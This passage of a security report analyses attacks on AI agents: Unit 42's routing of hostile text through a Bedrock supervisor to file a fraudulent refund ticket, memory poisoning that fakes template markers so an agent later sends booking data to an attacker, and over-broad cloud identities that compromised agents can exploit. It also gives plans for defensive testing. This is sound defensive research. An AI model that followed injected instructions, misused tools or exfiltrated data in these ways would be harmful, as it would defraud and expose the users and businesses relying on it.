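However, the general attacks never worked on GPT-5 in the travel environment, which the attacking program hadn't practised on. Against a strong model, an attacker may need to know what kind of work the agent does, even if the user's exact request matters little. The successful attacks on GPT-5 tended to fit the agent's work. One looked like an ordinary bill with payment instructions. Messages posing as system overrides mostly failed.

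Hofer and colleagues assumed in both conditions that the attacker knew the agent's tools, so their results don't settle the question about Palo Alto Networks' profiler. A direct test would give the tool list to one attacker and withhold it from another.

Two smaller experiments suggest that information about a target may add little on its own. *SIEVE* (2025) proposes a defence against indirect injection and tests it against an attacker that knows the defence's scoring rules. The attacker also saw a record of how the defence had handled the original attack, but could rewrite each attack only once. The attack success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%, and more attempts might have raised it further.

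*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tests reconnaissance more directly, although its targets answer questions from retrieved documents and don't use tools. The attacker normally asks the system six questions before writing a poisoned document for it to retrieve. A comparison with 100 targets per dataset did not establish that these questions improved the attack. They could still help slightly, or help more against agents whose tools differ more than document collections do.

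The independent evidence therefore supports half of the company's explanation well, since attackers who revise and repeat their attacks usually find much more than those who use a fixed list. The added benefit of profiling the agent's tools remains unknown.

An adaptive attacker can also learn about the agent during the attack. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test of Clawith, an open-source workplace platform. Promptfoo's attack software tried to obtain a confidential memo held by a private agent, but could talk only to a shared assistant. The assistant at first refused to help and later asked for proof of authorisation.

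In its fourth message, the software invented an approval from a project lead. The assistant accepted the approval but replied that it couldn't find the private agent. The fifth message told the assistant to contact that agent directly. The assistant did so, then posted the memo's three secret figures in a group chat. The platform's records confirmed the leak. The assistant's objections had given the software much of what it needed, without a separate profiling stage.

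The same software failed to get a secret key out of a coding agent in ten messages. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a failure doesn't prove an agent is secure. Palo Alto Networks' score of 11 is a good example of this.

A shop could run all four scans from the table on a copy of its refund agent. Each scan should pursue the same goals, such as a refund above $100 or access to another customer's order, and judge success by the mock tools' logs. If the adaptive attacker gets five attempts, the shop could send each fixed attack five times to keep the number of tries equal. If fixed attacks that mention the refund tool do nearly as well as adaptive ones, the shop can rerun them after every change to the agent and save the slower adaptive scan for major releases.

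## An attack through a team of Bedrock agents

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, published in April 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes an attack on agents hosted on Amazon's Bedrock Agents Classic. Through only a chat window, a user reached individual agents behind it and had one of them file a fraudulent refund request. The attack exploited text that Amazon supplies to many customers. When the researchers switched on Amazon's own guardrail, it stopped the attack.

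### The application and the two routing modes

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports multi-agent collaboration* announced the general release of teams of agents in March 2025. A developer makes one agent the supervisor and attaches collaborators, each with its own job and tools. The supervisor uses the developer's plain-language descriptions to decide which agent should handle a request. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant with separate collaborators for existing loans, new applications and general questions.

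Unit 42 attacked a sample application that AWS uses in a public workshop on energy management. The application's three collaborator agents forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce consumption at peak times. The attacker was a legitimate user of the chatbot. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default prompt templates, and the researchers left two defences off, the guardrail and pre-processing. In pre-processing, a model classifies each message and decides whether it is valid before the agent acts on it. The researchers owned the agents and the accounts, and they found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

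The published screenshots show a button for hiding the trace, so the researchers could evidently see more than a customer would. The finished attacks needed only the chat window, but the trace would have made them easier to develop.

A team can handle a user's messages in two ways. In supervisor mode, every message goes to the supervisor, which divides up the task, delegates the parts and combines the answers. In supervisor with routing mode (routing mode for short), each message first goes to a lightweight router. The router sends simple requests to a collaborator, which answers the user directly, and passes complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor.

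If the shop split its refund agent into a team, a simple question like "Where is my lamp?" might go directly to a delivery agent. A message about a broken lamp, a changed address and a missing invoice would go to the supervisor. The two modes hinder an attacker differently. A supervisor may reword a hostile message before passing it on, and a router may send it to the wrong agent.

### From the chat window to a chosen agent

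Unit 42 divided the attack into four stages.

1. **Detect the mode.** Amazon's default template for the router contains a labelled list of collaborators. Its template for the supervisor describes a tool for sending messages to other agents. The researchers wrote a message that called for different behaviour depending on which of these the model could see. In the screenshots, supervisor mode produced a greeting and routing mode produced an apology.
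2. **Discover the collaborators.** The next message asked for something broader than any one collaborator's job, so that even a router would pass it to the supervisor. The supervisor's template forbids it to disclose its tools or the names of its agents. The researchers instead asked what each collaborator could do, as if another assistant needed to know where to send work. The supervisor gave no exact names, but it described the jobs well enough to tell the agents apart.
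3. **Deliver a message.** In supervisor mode, the attacker identified the target by its job and told the supervisor to forward a text through its messaging tool without changing it. In routing mode, the attacker only had to mention the target's speciality clearly enough for the router to choose it.
4. **Exploit the target.** The forwarded text then tried to make the collaborator reveal something or misuse a tool.

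The first two stages only gather information, none of which has to be secret. The delivery stage is the more serious failure, because the supervisor let a customer decide how it used an internal tool. The collaborator may also give more weight to text from the supervisor, though Unit 42 didn't test this.

In its description of one screenshot, Unit 42 writes that the supervisor listed four collaborators, but the application has three. Either the description or the supervisor's answer is wrong.

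### Three outcomes and the evidence for them

In supervisor mode, the solar panel agent disclosed a paraphrase of its instructions, including its role, its abilities and some of its operating rules. Unit 42 shows the reply but doesn't compare it with the real instructions, so a reader can't tell how much the agent left out or made up. The sample application is public, however, so anyone can make the comparison.

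In routing mode, the agent for peak consumption described the purpose, required inputs and expected output of each of its tools. The evidence is again the agent's own reply. These details would help an attacker more than the instructions would, because they show what a tool call has to contain.

The evidence for the fraudulent refund is better. The solar panel agent can open support tickets, but it should do so only for panel problems that it can't resolve automatically. The attacker's message described an urgent hardware failure and asked for a ticket with a refund. The agent complied, and the tool call appears in its log.

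Unit 42 says the log contains exactly what the attacker supplied, but the amounts in its descriptions of the screenshots don't match. In those descriptions, the attacker asks for a refund of 20,000 and 1,000 free credits, while the refund in the conversation and the log is 10,000 credits. The screenshots may come from different runs, or a description may be wrong. The agent misused the tool whichever figure is right, but the claim of an exact match needs checking against the images.

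Unit 42 also says that the ticket "issues a refund and credits to the attacker", but the log shows only a call to a ticket tool, which creates a request. Any payment depends on how tickets are handled afterwards, and a person who reads them might well reject one for 20,000. The attacker's message also supplied the customer number. If the tool didn't check that number against the user's login, the attacker could have opened tickets in other people's names.

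Unit 42 reports no success rates, so the study shows that the attacks can work but not how often. It also doesn't compare them with an ordinary request, such as a customer asking the chatbot to open a ticket for a refund. If that would have worked too, the elaborate delivery added nothing, and the weakness is in a tool that accepts whatever the agent writes.

### Templates that many customers share

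A prompt template is the text that surrounds the developer's instructions and the user's message when they reach the model. According to AWS's *Enhance agent's accuracy using advanced prompt templates in Amazon Bedrock*, every new agent on Agents Classic starts with default templates, including one for the router. AWS lets customers read and edit these templates, and Unit 42 has published the router and supervisor templates in full.

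An attacker can therefore study much of the target's prompt without sending the target a message. The attacker knows what the router's list looks like, what the messaging tool is called and which disclosures the supervisor must refuse. If the shop had written its own agent loop, an outsider would have to extract or guess all of this.

A probe written against the default templates may therefore work on many companies' agents. The message that detects the mode is unrelated to energy management, and the delivery message needs only a new description of the target. Exploitation transfers less well because it depends on the tools each developer has added. A tester could use fixed messages for the early stages and an adaptive attacker for the last one.

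Unit 42 tested its messages on only one application and one model, so it is plausible but unproven that they would work elsewhere. CAISI found that attacks developed on office tasks also worked in banking and travel environments, but it kept the model the same. A message that works on Nova Premier could fail on another model given the same template.

The same two researchers had attacked Bedrock's templates before. In their conference talk *Breaking AI Agents*, Chen and Lu (2025) described persuading an agent to skip its input checks and then attacking a database through one of its tools. They also exploited the template that summarises sessions for long-term memory.

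Rewording the templates would probably break Unit 42's detection message, but it is a weak defence. An attacker can find other questions that reveal the same information, and the ticket tool would still accept the same requests.

Moving to AgentCore would change more, since AWS says that the AgentCore harness doesn't directly reproduce the separate templates for each stage and that routing mode is "not straightforward today". A developer can still build a supervisor by giving an agent other agents as tools. A tester would need to rewrite Unit 42's messages for such a team, but should still check whether the supervisor forwards a customer's text unchanged.

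### Turning the stages into an automated test

A program can check the result of each stage, mostly from the trace. AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* lists the records that a team of agents produces.

| Stage | What the probe tries to achieve | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the mode | A reply that differs between the modes | Whether the trace contains a router step, and whether the probe's conclusion agrees |
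| Discover the collaborators | A description of every collaborator | Whether the supervisor handled the message, and how the reply compares with the configuration |
| Deliver a message | An exact text in front of a chosen agent | The collaborator's name, and whether the text it received matches the text sent |
| Exploit the target | A forbidden tool call | The tool's name, the inputs and the output |

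A tester who controls the account can read the mode and the collaborator agents from the configuration, and so can skip the first two stages and start with delivery. Running those stages anyway shows what an outsider could learn.

According to AWS's documentation, the record of what a collaborator received appears if routing is on for the supervisor. Read literally, this means that the record is missing in supervisor mode, which could make the delivery check misleading. The tester should check this by sending a harmless message in each mode. If the record is missing, the collaborator's own part of the trace should still show the prompt that its model received and the chain of agents that forwarded the request.

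The apology that reveals routing mode looks like a refusal, so a judge model reading the reply would probably count a successful detection as a failed attack. A guardrail's block message might be a similar apology, since the developer chooses its wording. The trace distinguishes the two cases because it records whether the guardrail intervened.

Disclosed instructions are harder to score because the agent may paraphrase them. A paraphrase would omit a secret code planted in the instructions but might keep an unusual rule. For example, the shop could tell a test copy of its agent that refunds on green lamps require two photographs. If the agent mentions that requirement to an attacker, it has disclosed its real instructions rather than invented plausible ones.

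The tester should report a success rate for each stage as well as for the whole chain. For example, in 50 runs the hostile text might reach the refund agent unchanged 40 times and produce a fraudulent ticket in 10 of those. The chain would then succeed in 20% of runs, and the refund agent would fail in 25% of the cases where the text reaches it. If the developer rewrites the supervisor's instructions and the text then gets through in only 4 of 50 runs, the overall rate should drop to about 2%. The refund agent would still be as easy to mislead, so an attacker who finds another route to it could exploit the same weakness.

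### Amazon's guardrail

AWS responded to the findings by recommending its guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that the guardrail stopped every attack in the study. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing filter, so its confirmation deserves some weight. AWS also names the default pre-processing step as a protection.

Customers can't assume that the guardrail or the pre-processing step is on. According to AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent*, the developer has to attach the guardrail. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about pre-processing. *PromptConfiguration* lists the step as off by default, but an AWS page for its deployment templates listed it as on in September 2025, so developers need to check the agent's setting.

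An attached guardrail's protection also depends on its settings. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four strength levels, including "none", and a choice between blocking an attack and only recording it. Only the Standard tier detects attempts to extract an agent's instructions. To use that tier, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), customers must let Amazon process guardrail requests in other regions, which some companies' data rules may forbid. Two of Unit 42's three attacks extracted instructions or tool descriptions, but the study doesn't report which tier or strength stopped them, so customers with weaker settings can't rely on the same result.

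Developers who write their own agent loop, for example on AgentCore, must also put tags around the customer's text if their code calls a model through Amazon's InvokeModel operation. Without those tags, the guardrail doesn't check for prompt attacks.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Unit 42 wrote its messages for agents that had no filter, and it does not report trying to revise them after the guardrail blocked them. An attacker can reword a blocked message and try again.

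The closest evidence on what happens next comes from *BrowseSafe++*, in which Chen and colleagues ran an agent on the same tasks with and without a filter they had trained to detect injections. The filter blocked 94.53% of the original attacks. When the attacking program could make up to 64 attempts per task, it succeeded on 93.55% of tasks without the filter and 84.18% with it. The filter therefore reduced the persistent attacker's success rate by about a tenth, whereas a test with only the original attacks would suggest that it removes nearly all the risk.

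Other defences have fared badly too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, mostly with success rates above 90%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also cites a study of eight defences against indirect injection, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. It attributes such results to attackers who can inspect the model or work out the boundary between what a defence blocks and what it allows. A customer using the shop's chat window can't inspect the model and learns about the filter only from which messages it blocks, so these rates may overstate what they could achieve.

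The effect of adapting an attack is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks, using the most successful of each kind against each of several defences. On a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second small model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed rate.

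Filters still help somewhat against persistent attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) analyses a public contest in which participants kept revising emails to make an assistant send a message. Detection filters blocked many emails that had already worked against the model.

None of these figures measures the success rate of Amazon's guardrail, which might do better or worse. But AWS says a filter can't anticipate every way of encoding a hostile request. Trying to decode them all would slow the system down and flag harmless text such as product codes.

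Checks in ordinary code have held up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking program spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Code that inspected the replies before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This test favoured code, because the code could search for the exact secrets being protected.

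*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the shop's problem because it tests rules on tool calls. Progent, a system that enforces such rules outside the model, cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent did no better. The study tested only one such design, written by hand, so a program that kept revising its attacks might have found a gap.

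For the solar panel agent, a comparable rule could reject any ticket that contains a refund, or send it to a person. If the ticket has a separate field for refunds, rewording the message to the agent wouldn't change what the rule checks. If the refund is just a sentence in a description, the rule has to interpret language, and rewording could get past it as it could with the filter.

### Scanning with the guardrail on and off

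A scan with the guardrail on measures how exposed the agent is to the attacks in the scan. A scan with it off shows what an attacker could do after getting past the filter. Suppose 40 of 200 attacks succeed with the guardrail off and 2 succeed with it on. A company that ran only the scan with the guardrail on would see a 1% success rate and might stop there, unaware that 38 more attacks could work if reworded to evade the filter.

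The scan without the guardrail also shows more clearly how well a repair works. If the developer restricts the ticket tool and successful attacks fall from 40 to 6, the agent has become much safer. With the guardrail on, the same repair might reduce the count from 2 to 1, a change that can't be distinguished from chance.

In Amazon's record-only setting, the guardrail records which messages it would have blocked but lets them through. A single run therefore shows both the guardrail's decision and the agent's response for each attack. A scan with blocking turned on is still needed, because an adaptive attacker learns from being blocked.

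On Agents Classic, the tester can save one version of the team with the guardrail and one without, and give each its own alias. Each agent in a team can have its own guardrail, so the tester should record which agents have one. If the shop puts a guardrail only on the supervisor, the tester should check whether it also screens messages that the router sends directly to a collaborator.

Both scans should include messages from ordinary customers, because a guardrail that blocks every attack would be of little use to the shop if it also blocked one customer in five. Someone who writes "ignore my last message, I've found the receipt" is correcting a mistake, but the sentence resembles an injection. False alarms can be that common. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a detector, it flagged about a fifth of harmless web pages, while the small detector they had trained for the job flagged between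 1.35% and 7.40%.

The 40 attacks that worked with the guardrail off are the best starting point for an adaptive scan with it on. The tester already knows that these attacks can mislead the agent, so the attacking program can use all its attempts to find wording that the guardrail lets through.

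## Instructions planted in a Bedrock agent's memory

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes an attack in which a customer gave a chatbot a link, and days later the chatbot sent that customer's booking details to the attacker's server. The attacker never used the chatbot, whereas in the same two researchers' later attack on a team of agents, the attacker typed into the chat. The conversation in which the customer shared the link looked harmless, so a test that scores one reply at a time would have passed the chatbot.

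### The travel assistant and the hostile page

The researchers built a simple travel assistant on Agents Classic that could book, look up and cancel trips, and read websites. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default prompt templates. They turned memory on, gave each user a separate memory and left the guardrail off.

The attacker's web page listed five US national parks and their nearest airports. Text below the list was invisible to visitors, but the agent received it when it fetched the page. The attacker still had to persuade a user to give the agent the link. When the user did, the agent replied with ordinary travel information and didn't mention the hidden text.

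This injection targeted a separate model call that Amazon's service makes after the conversation ends, whereas most indirect injections try to change what the agent does next.

### How the instruction got into later sessions

At the end of a session, Agents Classic asks a model to summarize the transcript. The transcript includes tool results as well as messages, so it contained the whole web page, which was the only part the attacker had written.

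Amazon's template marks where the transcript begins and ends. The hidden text on the page imitated those marks, which made the attacker's instructions look as if they were outside the transcript, among Amazon's own directions for writing the summary. An invented exchange between a user and the assistant then repeated the instructions to make the model more likely to include them in the summary.

Two features of the template probably helped the attack. It requires "at least" two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, so the model can add others. It also includes an instruction never to forget any detail. In the study, the model summarised the goals and actions correctly, then added the attacker's instructions under an invented topic called "validation goal", and the service stored the whole summary.

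In each later session, the service copies the stored summaries into the system instructions section of the agent's prompt. Text from a stranger's web page therefore ended up beside the developer's rules, which the model is trained to prioritize.

When the user returned several days later to book another trip, the agent's plan included the attacker's steps. The user saw only a normal booking, but the agent also added the booking details to a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with its web-reading tool.

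Unit 42 shows the stored summary, the later prompt and the agent's plan with the tool call, which is good evidence that the attack worked. Unit 42 says the agent leaked the user's conversation history, but the tool call described in the article carried booking information. The article gives no success rate and covers one agent on one model.

People also try to poison agents' memories outside the laboratory. According to the website Automation Switch, Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026. The count doesn't show how often they worked.

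A planted instruction can stay in memory for 30 days by default, or up to 365 if developers extend the retention period, according to AWS's *Enable agent memory*. Developers can also limit how many recent summaries enter the prompt. With a limit of five, the hostile summary would drop out after five more sessions. But the template also includes earlier summaries, so the model might copy the instruction into a new one and preserve it past both limits. Unit 42 doesn't report testing this.

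### Why a single-reply probe misses the attack

Suppose the shop's refund agent can open courier-tracking pages, and someone sets up a fake one with a hidden instruction. A probe opens a session, asks the agent to check the page and scores the reply. The agent answers that the lamp is out for delivery, and the probe records a pass. The trace doesn't help either, because it shows only that the agent opened the page as asked.

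The next probe is unlikely to find the problem. If the connector sends no memory ID, Agents Classic doesn't store the turn, so nothing gets planted. If the connector uses a new memory ID for every attack, a sensible precaution in other tests, the agent never loads the hostile summary.

### A test across two sessions

The tester needs a copy of the agent with memory on, and a web page whose hidden text tells the agent to open an address on the tester's own server whenever it handles an order. A visit to that address does no harm and is easy to detect. Each run then has five steps:

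1. Open a session with an unused memory ID and ask the agent to check the page. Confirm in the trace that the hidden text came back with the page, because a page-reading tool might strip it out.
2. End the session. AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory* gives two ways to do this: send a request with the same session ID that marks the session as ended, or let the idle timeout expire.
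3. Wait for the summary, which can take several minutes to appear, according to AWS's *View memory sessions*. The connector can request the memory with an operation called GetAgentMemory until the summary arrives, then save a copy. If no summary arrives, the run is an error and shouldn't count as a pass.
4. Open a new session with the same memory ID and send an ordinary request, such as "Has the refund for my lamp gone through?"
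5. Look in the trace for a call to the tester's address, and check it against the server's log.

As a control, the tester repeats all five steps using the same page without the hidden text. If the agent still contacts the tester's server, the planted instruction isn't the cause. In a second control, the tester plants the instruction under one memory ID and sends the ordinary request under another. A call to the server in this run would be a worse finding, because it would mean one customer's memory can affect another customer.

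The simplest reset is to use a new memory ID and a fresh copy of the orders for each run. A tester who has to reuse an ID can delete its stored sessions, but should then request the memory again to confirm that it is empty. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* reports that deleting only the raw data from an agent's memory left the information recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases.

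The tester should record separately whether the instruction reached the summary and whether the agent obeyed it. If the summary contains the instruction in 20 of 50 runs and the agent acts on it in 12 of those, the attack success rate is 24%, but scoring only the first reply would give 0%. A better summary template should reduce how often the instruction reaches the summary, and restricting the web tool should reduce how often the agent acts on it.

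Reading the saved summaries is safer than searching them for a secret code, because a summary could lose the code but keep the instruction. The same study found that condensing conversations into key facts cut the recovery of planted strings by 76% on one model and 64% on another.

At five minutes each, 50 attacks and 50 controls would take more than eight hours if run one after another. Each run has its own memory ID, so the tester can do many at once.

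### The same test on other memory services

| | Agents Classic | AgentCore harness | Google Memory Bank | Foundry memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the service stores | Session summaries | Facts, summaries, preferences or episodes, as configured | Short, separate facts | User profile, chat summaries and procedures |
| How it enters a later prompt | With the system instructions | Through an automatic search | Through the agent's code | Partly at the start, partly through a search on each turn |
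| What both sessions must share | Memory ID | Actor ID | Scope, such as a user ID | Scope, such as a user ID |
| When to start the second session | When GetAgentMemory returns the summary | When the new record appears, often after a minute or more | When the new memory appears in the scope | After at least five minutes without activity |
| Simplest reset | New memory ID | New actor ID, or a new harness if memories span users | New scope | New scope, up to 100 in each store |

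AWS's *Memory* explains that an AgentCore harness created through the API gets managed memory unless the developer configures it otherwise. Before the agent reasons about a message, the harness searches its long-term memory and adds the results to the conversation. By default, it retrieves up to ten records for each type of memory.

Because of this search, a planted record on AgentCore reaches the prompt only if it is relevant enough to the new request, whereas on Agents Classic a recent summary enters the prompt whatever the customer asks. A planted record easily meets that condition in a test account with almost nothing else in memory. The tester should first store some ordinary conversations, so that the search has other records to return, as it would for a real customer.

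The type of memory also matters. AWS's *User preference memory strategy* says that user preference memory reads only user and assistant messages, so it would skip hidden text in a tracking page unless the agent repeated it. For episodic memory, which records how the agent handled past tasks, AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* recommends including tool results. The service can also draw general lessons from the episodes of several users. If the shop has enabled this, a hostile page that one customer opened could influence how the agent treats everyone. To test for this, the tester should plant the instruction as one customer and send the ordinary request as another.

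Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an attack that used a tool result to plant an instruction in AgentCore's memory. The targeted agent recorded sales leads in Salesforce, and the attacker controlled an outside server that supplied one of its tools. A reply from that server contained an instruction to encrypt the data the agent wrote to the customer database, and the agent did so in every later interaction.

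In August, AWS announced that developers can now feed activity logs and other structured data directly into AgentCore Memory, without a conversation (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports extracting memories from non-conversational JSON payloads*, 2026). If the shop fed in its order log, a hostile delivery note could reach the agent's memory before the agent had looked up the order. A test that plants text only through the chat would miss this route.

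Timing is easier on AgentCore than on Agents Classic. AWS can publish a notice whenever the service creates or changes a record, so the connector doesn't have to guess how long to wait.

Google's Memory Bank uses a model to extract facts from a session's messages and tool actions. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, the agent's code can later retrieve all memories in a user's scope or only those most similar to the conversation. The tester has to find out which method the agent uses, because a similarity search may leave out the planted memory. The model may also rephrase an instruction as a fact, such as "the user wants order details sent to this address", so the tester should look for the instruction's meaning rather than its exact wording.

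Google also lets developers give an agent a tool to write its own memories. An attacker could then use a hostile page to instruct the agent to save a false memory during the conversation, without having to manipulate a summariser afterwards. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* says the default service identity on Agent Runtime already has permission to read, write and generate memories. Unlike the attack on the travel assistant, a direct write should leave a tool call in the first session's trace.

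By default, Foundry's memory saves new information only after five minutes without activity. The sample code in Microsoft's *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)* sets this delay to one second but waits 65 seconds before starting the second conversation. With the default delay, a tester should therefore allow at least six minutes before starting the second conversation.

If the developer has set up a separate memory for each user, Foundry takes the user's identity from a request header or, without one, from the caller's Entra account. A connector that omits the header therefore puts every run from one test account into the same memory. Using a different user for each run avoids this, but the 50 attacks and 50 controls would then use all 100 scopes that Microsoft allows in each memory store.

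Procedural memory is probably the type to test most carefully on Foundry, because it stores routines for the agent to follow. Microsoft's documentation says it is on by default, but Brady warned in July 2026 that the Python library turned off any memory type the developer hadn't explicitly set, so the tester should check the store's actual settings. Microsoft also says a program can submit tool outputs for storage, so a tracking page could enter memory that way.

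### Defences and the steps they interrupt

Amazon recommended the guardrail and the default pre-processing step, the same two protections it recommended against the later attack on a team of agents. Unit 42 does not report testing the travel assistant with either one turned on.

Pre-processing seems poorly suited to stopping this attack because it checks the user's message, which here was an ordinary request with a link. The guardrail could work better if it inspects the fetched page or the finished summary. Running the two-session test with the guardrail on would show whether it works better.

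Amazon's guidance now recommends more than one filter. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against checking only what users send, because tool results, messages between agents and the merging of old memories can also carry hostile text into storage. For AgentCore, it recommends running a guardrail before the agent saves an event and again before the service consolidates its memories. AWS's *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* makes customers responsible for preventing memory poisoning.

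AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends a separate memory for each user, and digital signatures that reveal whether someone has altered a record. The travel assistant already had separate memories, which confined the damage to one user but didn't prevent it. Signatures wouldn't have helped, because the service itself wrote the hostile summary in the normal way, and a signature made then would still match when the agent read the summary back.

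Developers on Agents Classic can also supply their own code to process the summary before storage. Code that kept only the two expected topics would have removed "validation goal", though an attacker could then hide the instruction among the user's goals.

Unit 42 also recommends limiting which websites the agent can open. For the travel assistant, this would have blocked both the fetching of the hostile page and the later sending of the booking details. It would protect the refund agent less if the planted instruction arrived in a delivery note, which comes from the shop's own database. The limit would still stop the agent from sending data to a stranger's server, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following an instruction to approve refunds.

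## What a compromised agent can reach in the cloud account

The instruction planted in the travel assistant's memory could only make the assistant use its own tools, but an attacker who runs code inside an agent's environment is limited only by the permissions of the agent's service identity and the network connections the code can make. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, security researchers found that both limits were looser than many Google and Amazon customers would have expected. Most of these findings assume an attacker who already controls code or has a cloud account, so they don't show that someone typing in the chat window could do the same.

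### From a tool call to the service identity

An agent needs credentials to use a database or a storage service. On AgentCore, Amazon supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role through a metadata service, an internal address that programs in the agent's virtual machine can reach. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code running in that machine, including an attacker's, can collect these credentials.

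An attacker who only misuses the refund agent's lookup tool never handles these credentials and gets only one order per call, even if the role is broad. The role matters much more if the tool accepts free-form database queries, as Palo Alto Networks' financial assistant did. An attacker who can run code can try anything the role permits, even if the agent has no tool for it. An attacker who copies the credentials can use them from another computer until they expire.

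The role usually has to grant more access than serving any one customer requires. According to AWS, a role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the runtime's settings can't narrow them for a single request. If the refund agent reads the order database directly, its role must therefore cover every customer's orders.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends that a role have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. This is hard to apply to a shop's public chatbot, because customers have no rights in the shop's cloud account.

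AgentCore normally runs each session in a separate virtual machine, so code in one session can't read another session's files directly. But if the agent's role can read another agent's stored data, the code can request that data from AWS. The separation also depends on how the AWS customer hosts the agent. A newer option, described in AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, runs agents on servers in the customer's own account and makes the customer responsible for more of the security.

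### Google's default service agent

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that the researchers built with Google's Agent Development Kit and ran on Google's platform. They gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. After deployment, any call to the agent returned an access token for its service identity.

That identity was a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work in a customer's project. Its default permissions let the researchers read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the project. The shop's buckets might hold invoices, backups and customer lists unrelated to refunds.

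The token also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded private container images that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open and that contained the core software of Google's agent service. In the Google-managed project that hosted the agent, they found deployment files, one of which named a restricted internal bucket that the token didn't give access to.

This access exposed Google's proprietary code and could help an attacker look for further flaws, but Unit 42 didn't use it to reach another customer's data. Google told the researchers that the service agent can't alter the production images, so an attacker couldn't use them to plant code in other customers' agents.

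The researchers wrote the malicious tool and had permission to deploy it, so a chat message alone would not have been enough for this attack. A real attacker would need the same permission, or would have to trick a developer into deploying a ready-made agent with such a tool hidden inside. An agent built without a malicious tool might also be at risk if it has a tool that runs code, since a prompt injection could make that tool request the token, but the study didn't test this.

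Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. It also recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process, so the published code may no longer work, but Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions.

Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still names the same service agent as the default service account, and agents deployed to Agent Runtime share their service accounts. Google's newer agent identities are safer. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, by default an agent with its own identity can use models and reach only its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* adds that other accounts can't impersonate these identities. An organization should check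 which identity its agent uses to reach data.

### Attackers who already have a Google account in the project

Two months before Unit 42's study, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reached the same service agent by another route in *Double Agent*. Their attacker already has an account in the customer's project with permission to update agents, and uses it to replace an existing agent's code.

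In the demonstration, the researchers hid a remote-control program in a currency conversion tool. The attacker didn't need any storage permissions to deploy it, because the deployment process accepted code from a public bucket in any account. When someone used the tool, the program started and gave the researchers access to the machine, where they could collect the service agent's token. The token gave read access to the project's storage buckets, chat sessions and agent memories.

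The token's permissions covered every operation on memories, so an attacker could presumably also write false ones. The attacker would then be able to plant an instruction without the hostile web page that the attack on the travel assistant needed.

This attack would come from an insider or someone who has stolen an employee's account. For example, a contractor who maintains the shop's refund agent could replace its code to read the finance department's files. A customer using the chat window doesn't have permission to replace the code.

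Shparaga and Hasson's second route doesn't require an AI agent, but it works only against organizations that use Ray on Vertex AI, a service that runs large computing jobs on groups of machines. An account with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the group's main machine. From there, it could take the token of a different service agent, which could read and write stored files and data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

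Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team. That answer is partly reasonable for the first route, since anyone who can replace an agent's code can make it do whatever its identity permits, but it doesn't explain why the default identity could read every bucket. It is much less convincing for the second route, because few administrators would expect a read-only role to give someone full control of a machine.

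### Amazon's starter toolkit

Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit also favoured convenience over tight permissions. It is a command-line program that sets up the resources an agent needs. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates a role automatically if the developer doesn't name one. Unit 42 found that this role gave an agent access to resources throughout the AWS account, and called this "Agent God Mode".

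The researchers described how an attacker who controls one agent could take over another agent's memory. The role could read any agent's memory, but only with that memory's ID, which is hard to guess. It could also download any container image in the account. The attacker could download the target agent's image, find the memory ID in a file inside it, and then read or change the target's memory. At the shop, a compromised agent that only books staff holidays could expose the refund agent's conversations with customers.

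An attacker with the role could also call other agents and use every code interpreter in the account. Each interpreter can have its own role, so the attacker would gain that role's permissions too.

BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, lists further permissions in the toolkit's default role, including read access to all storage buckets, full access to the DynamoDB database service, and access to every password or key in Secrets Manager. Unit 42 doesn't mention these, so the two companies may have examined different versions of the toolkit.

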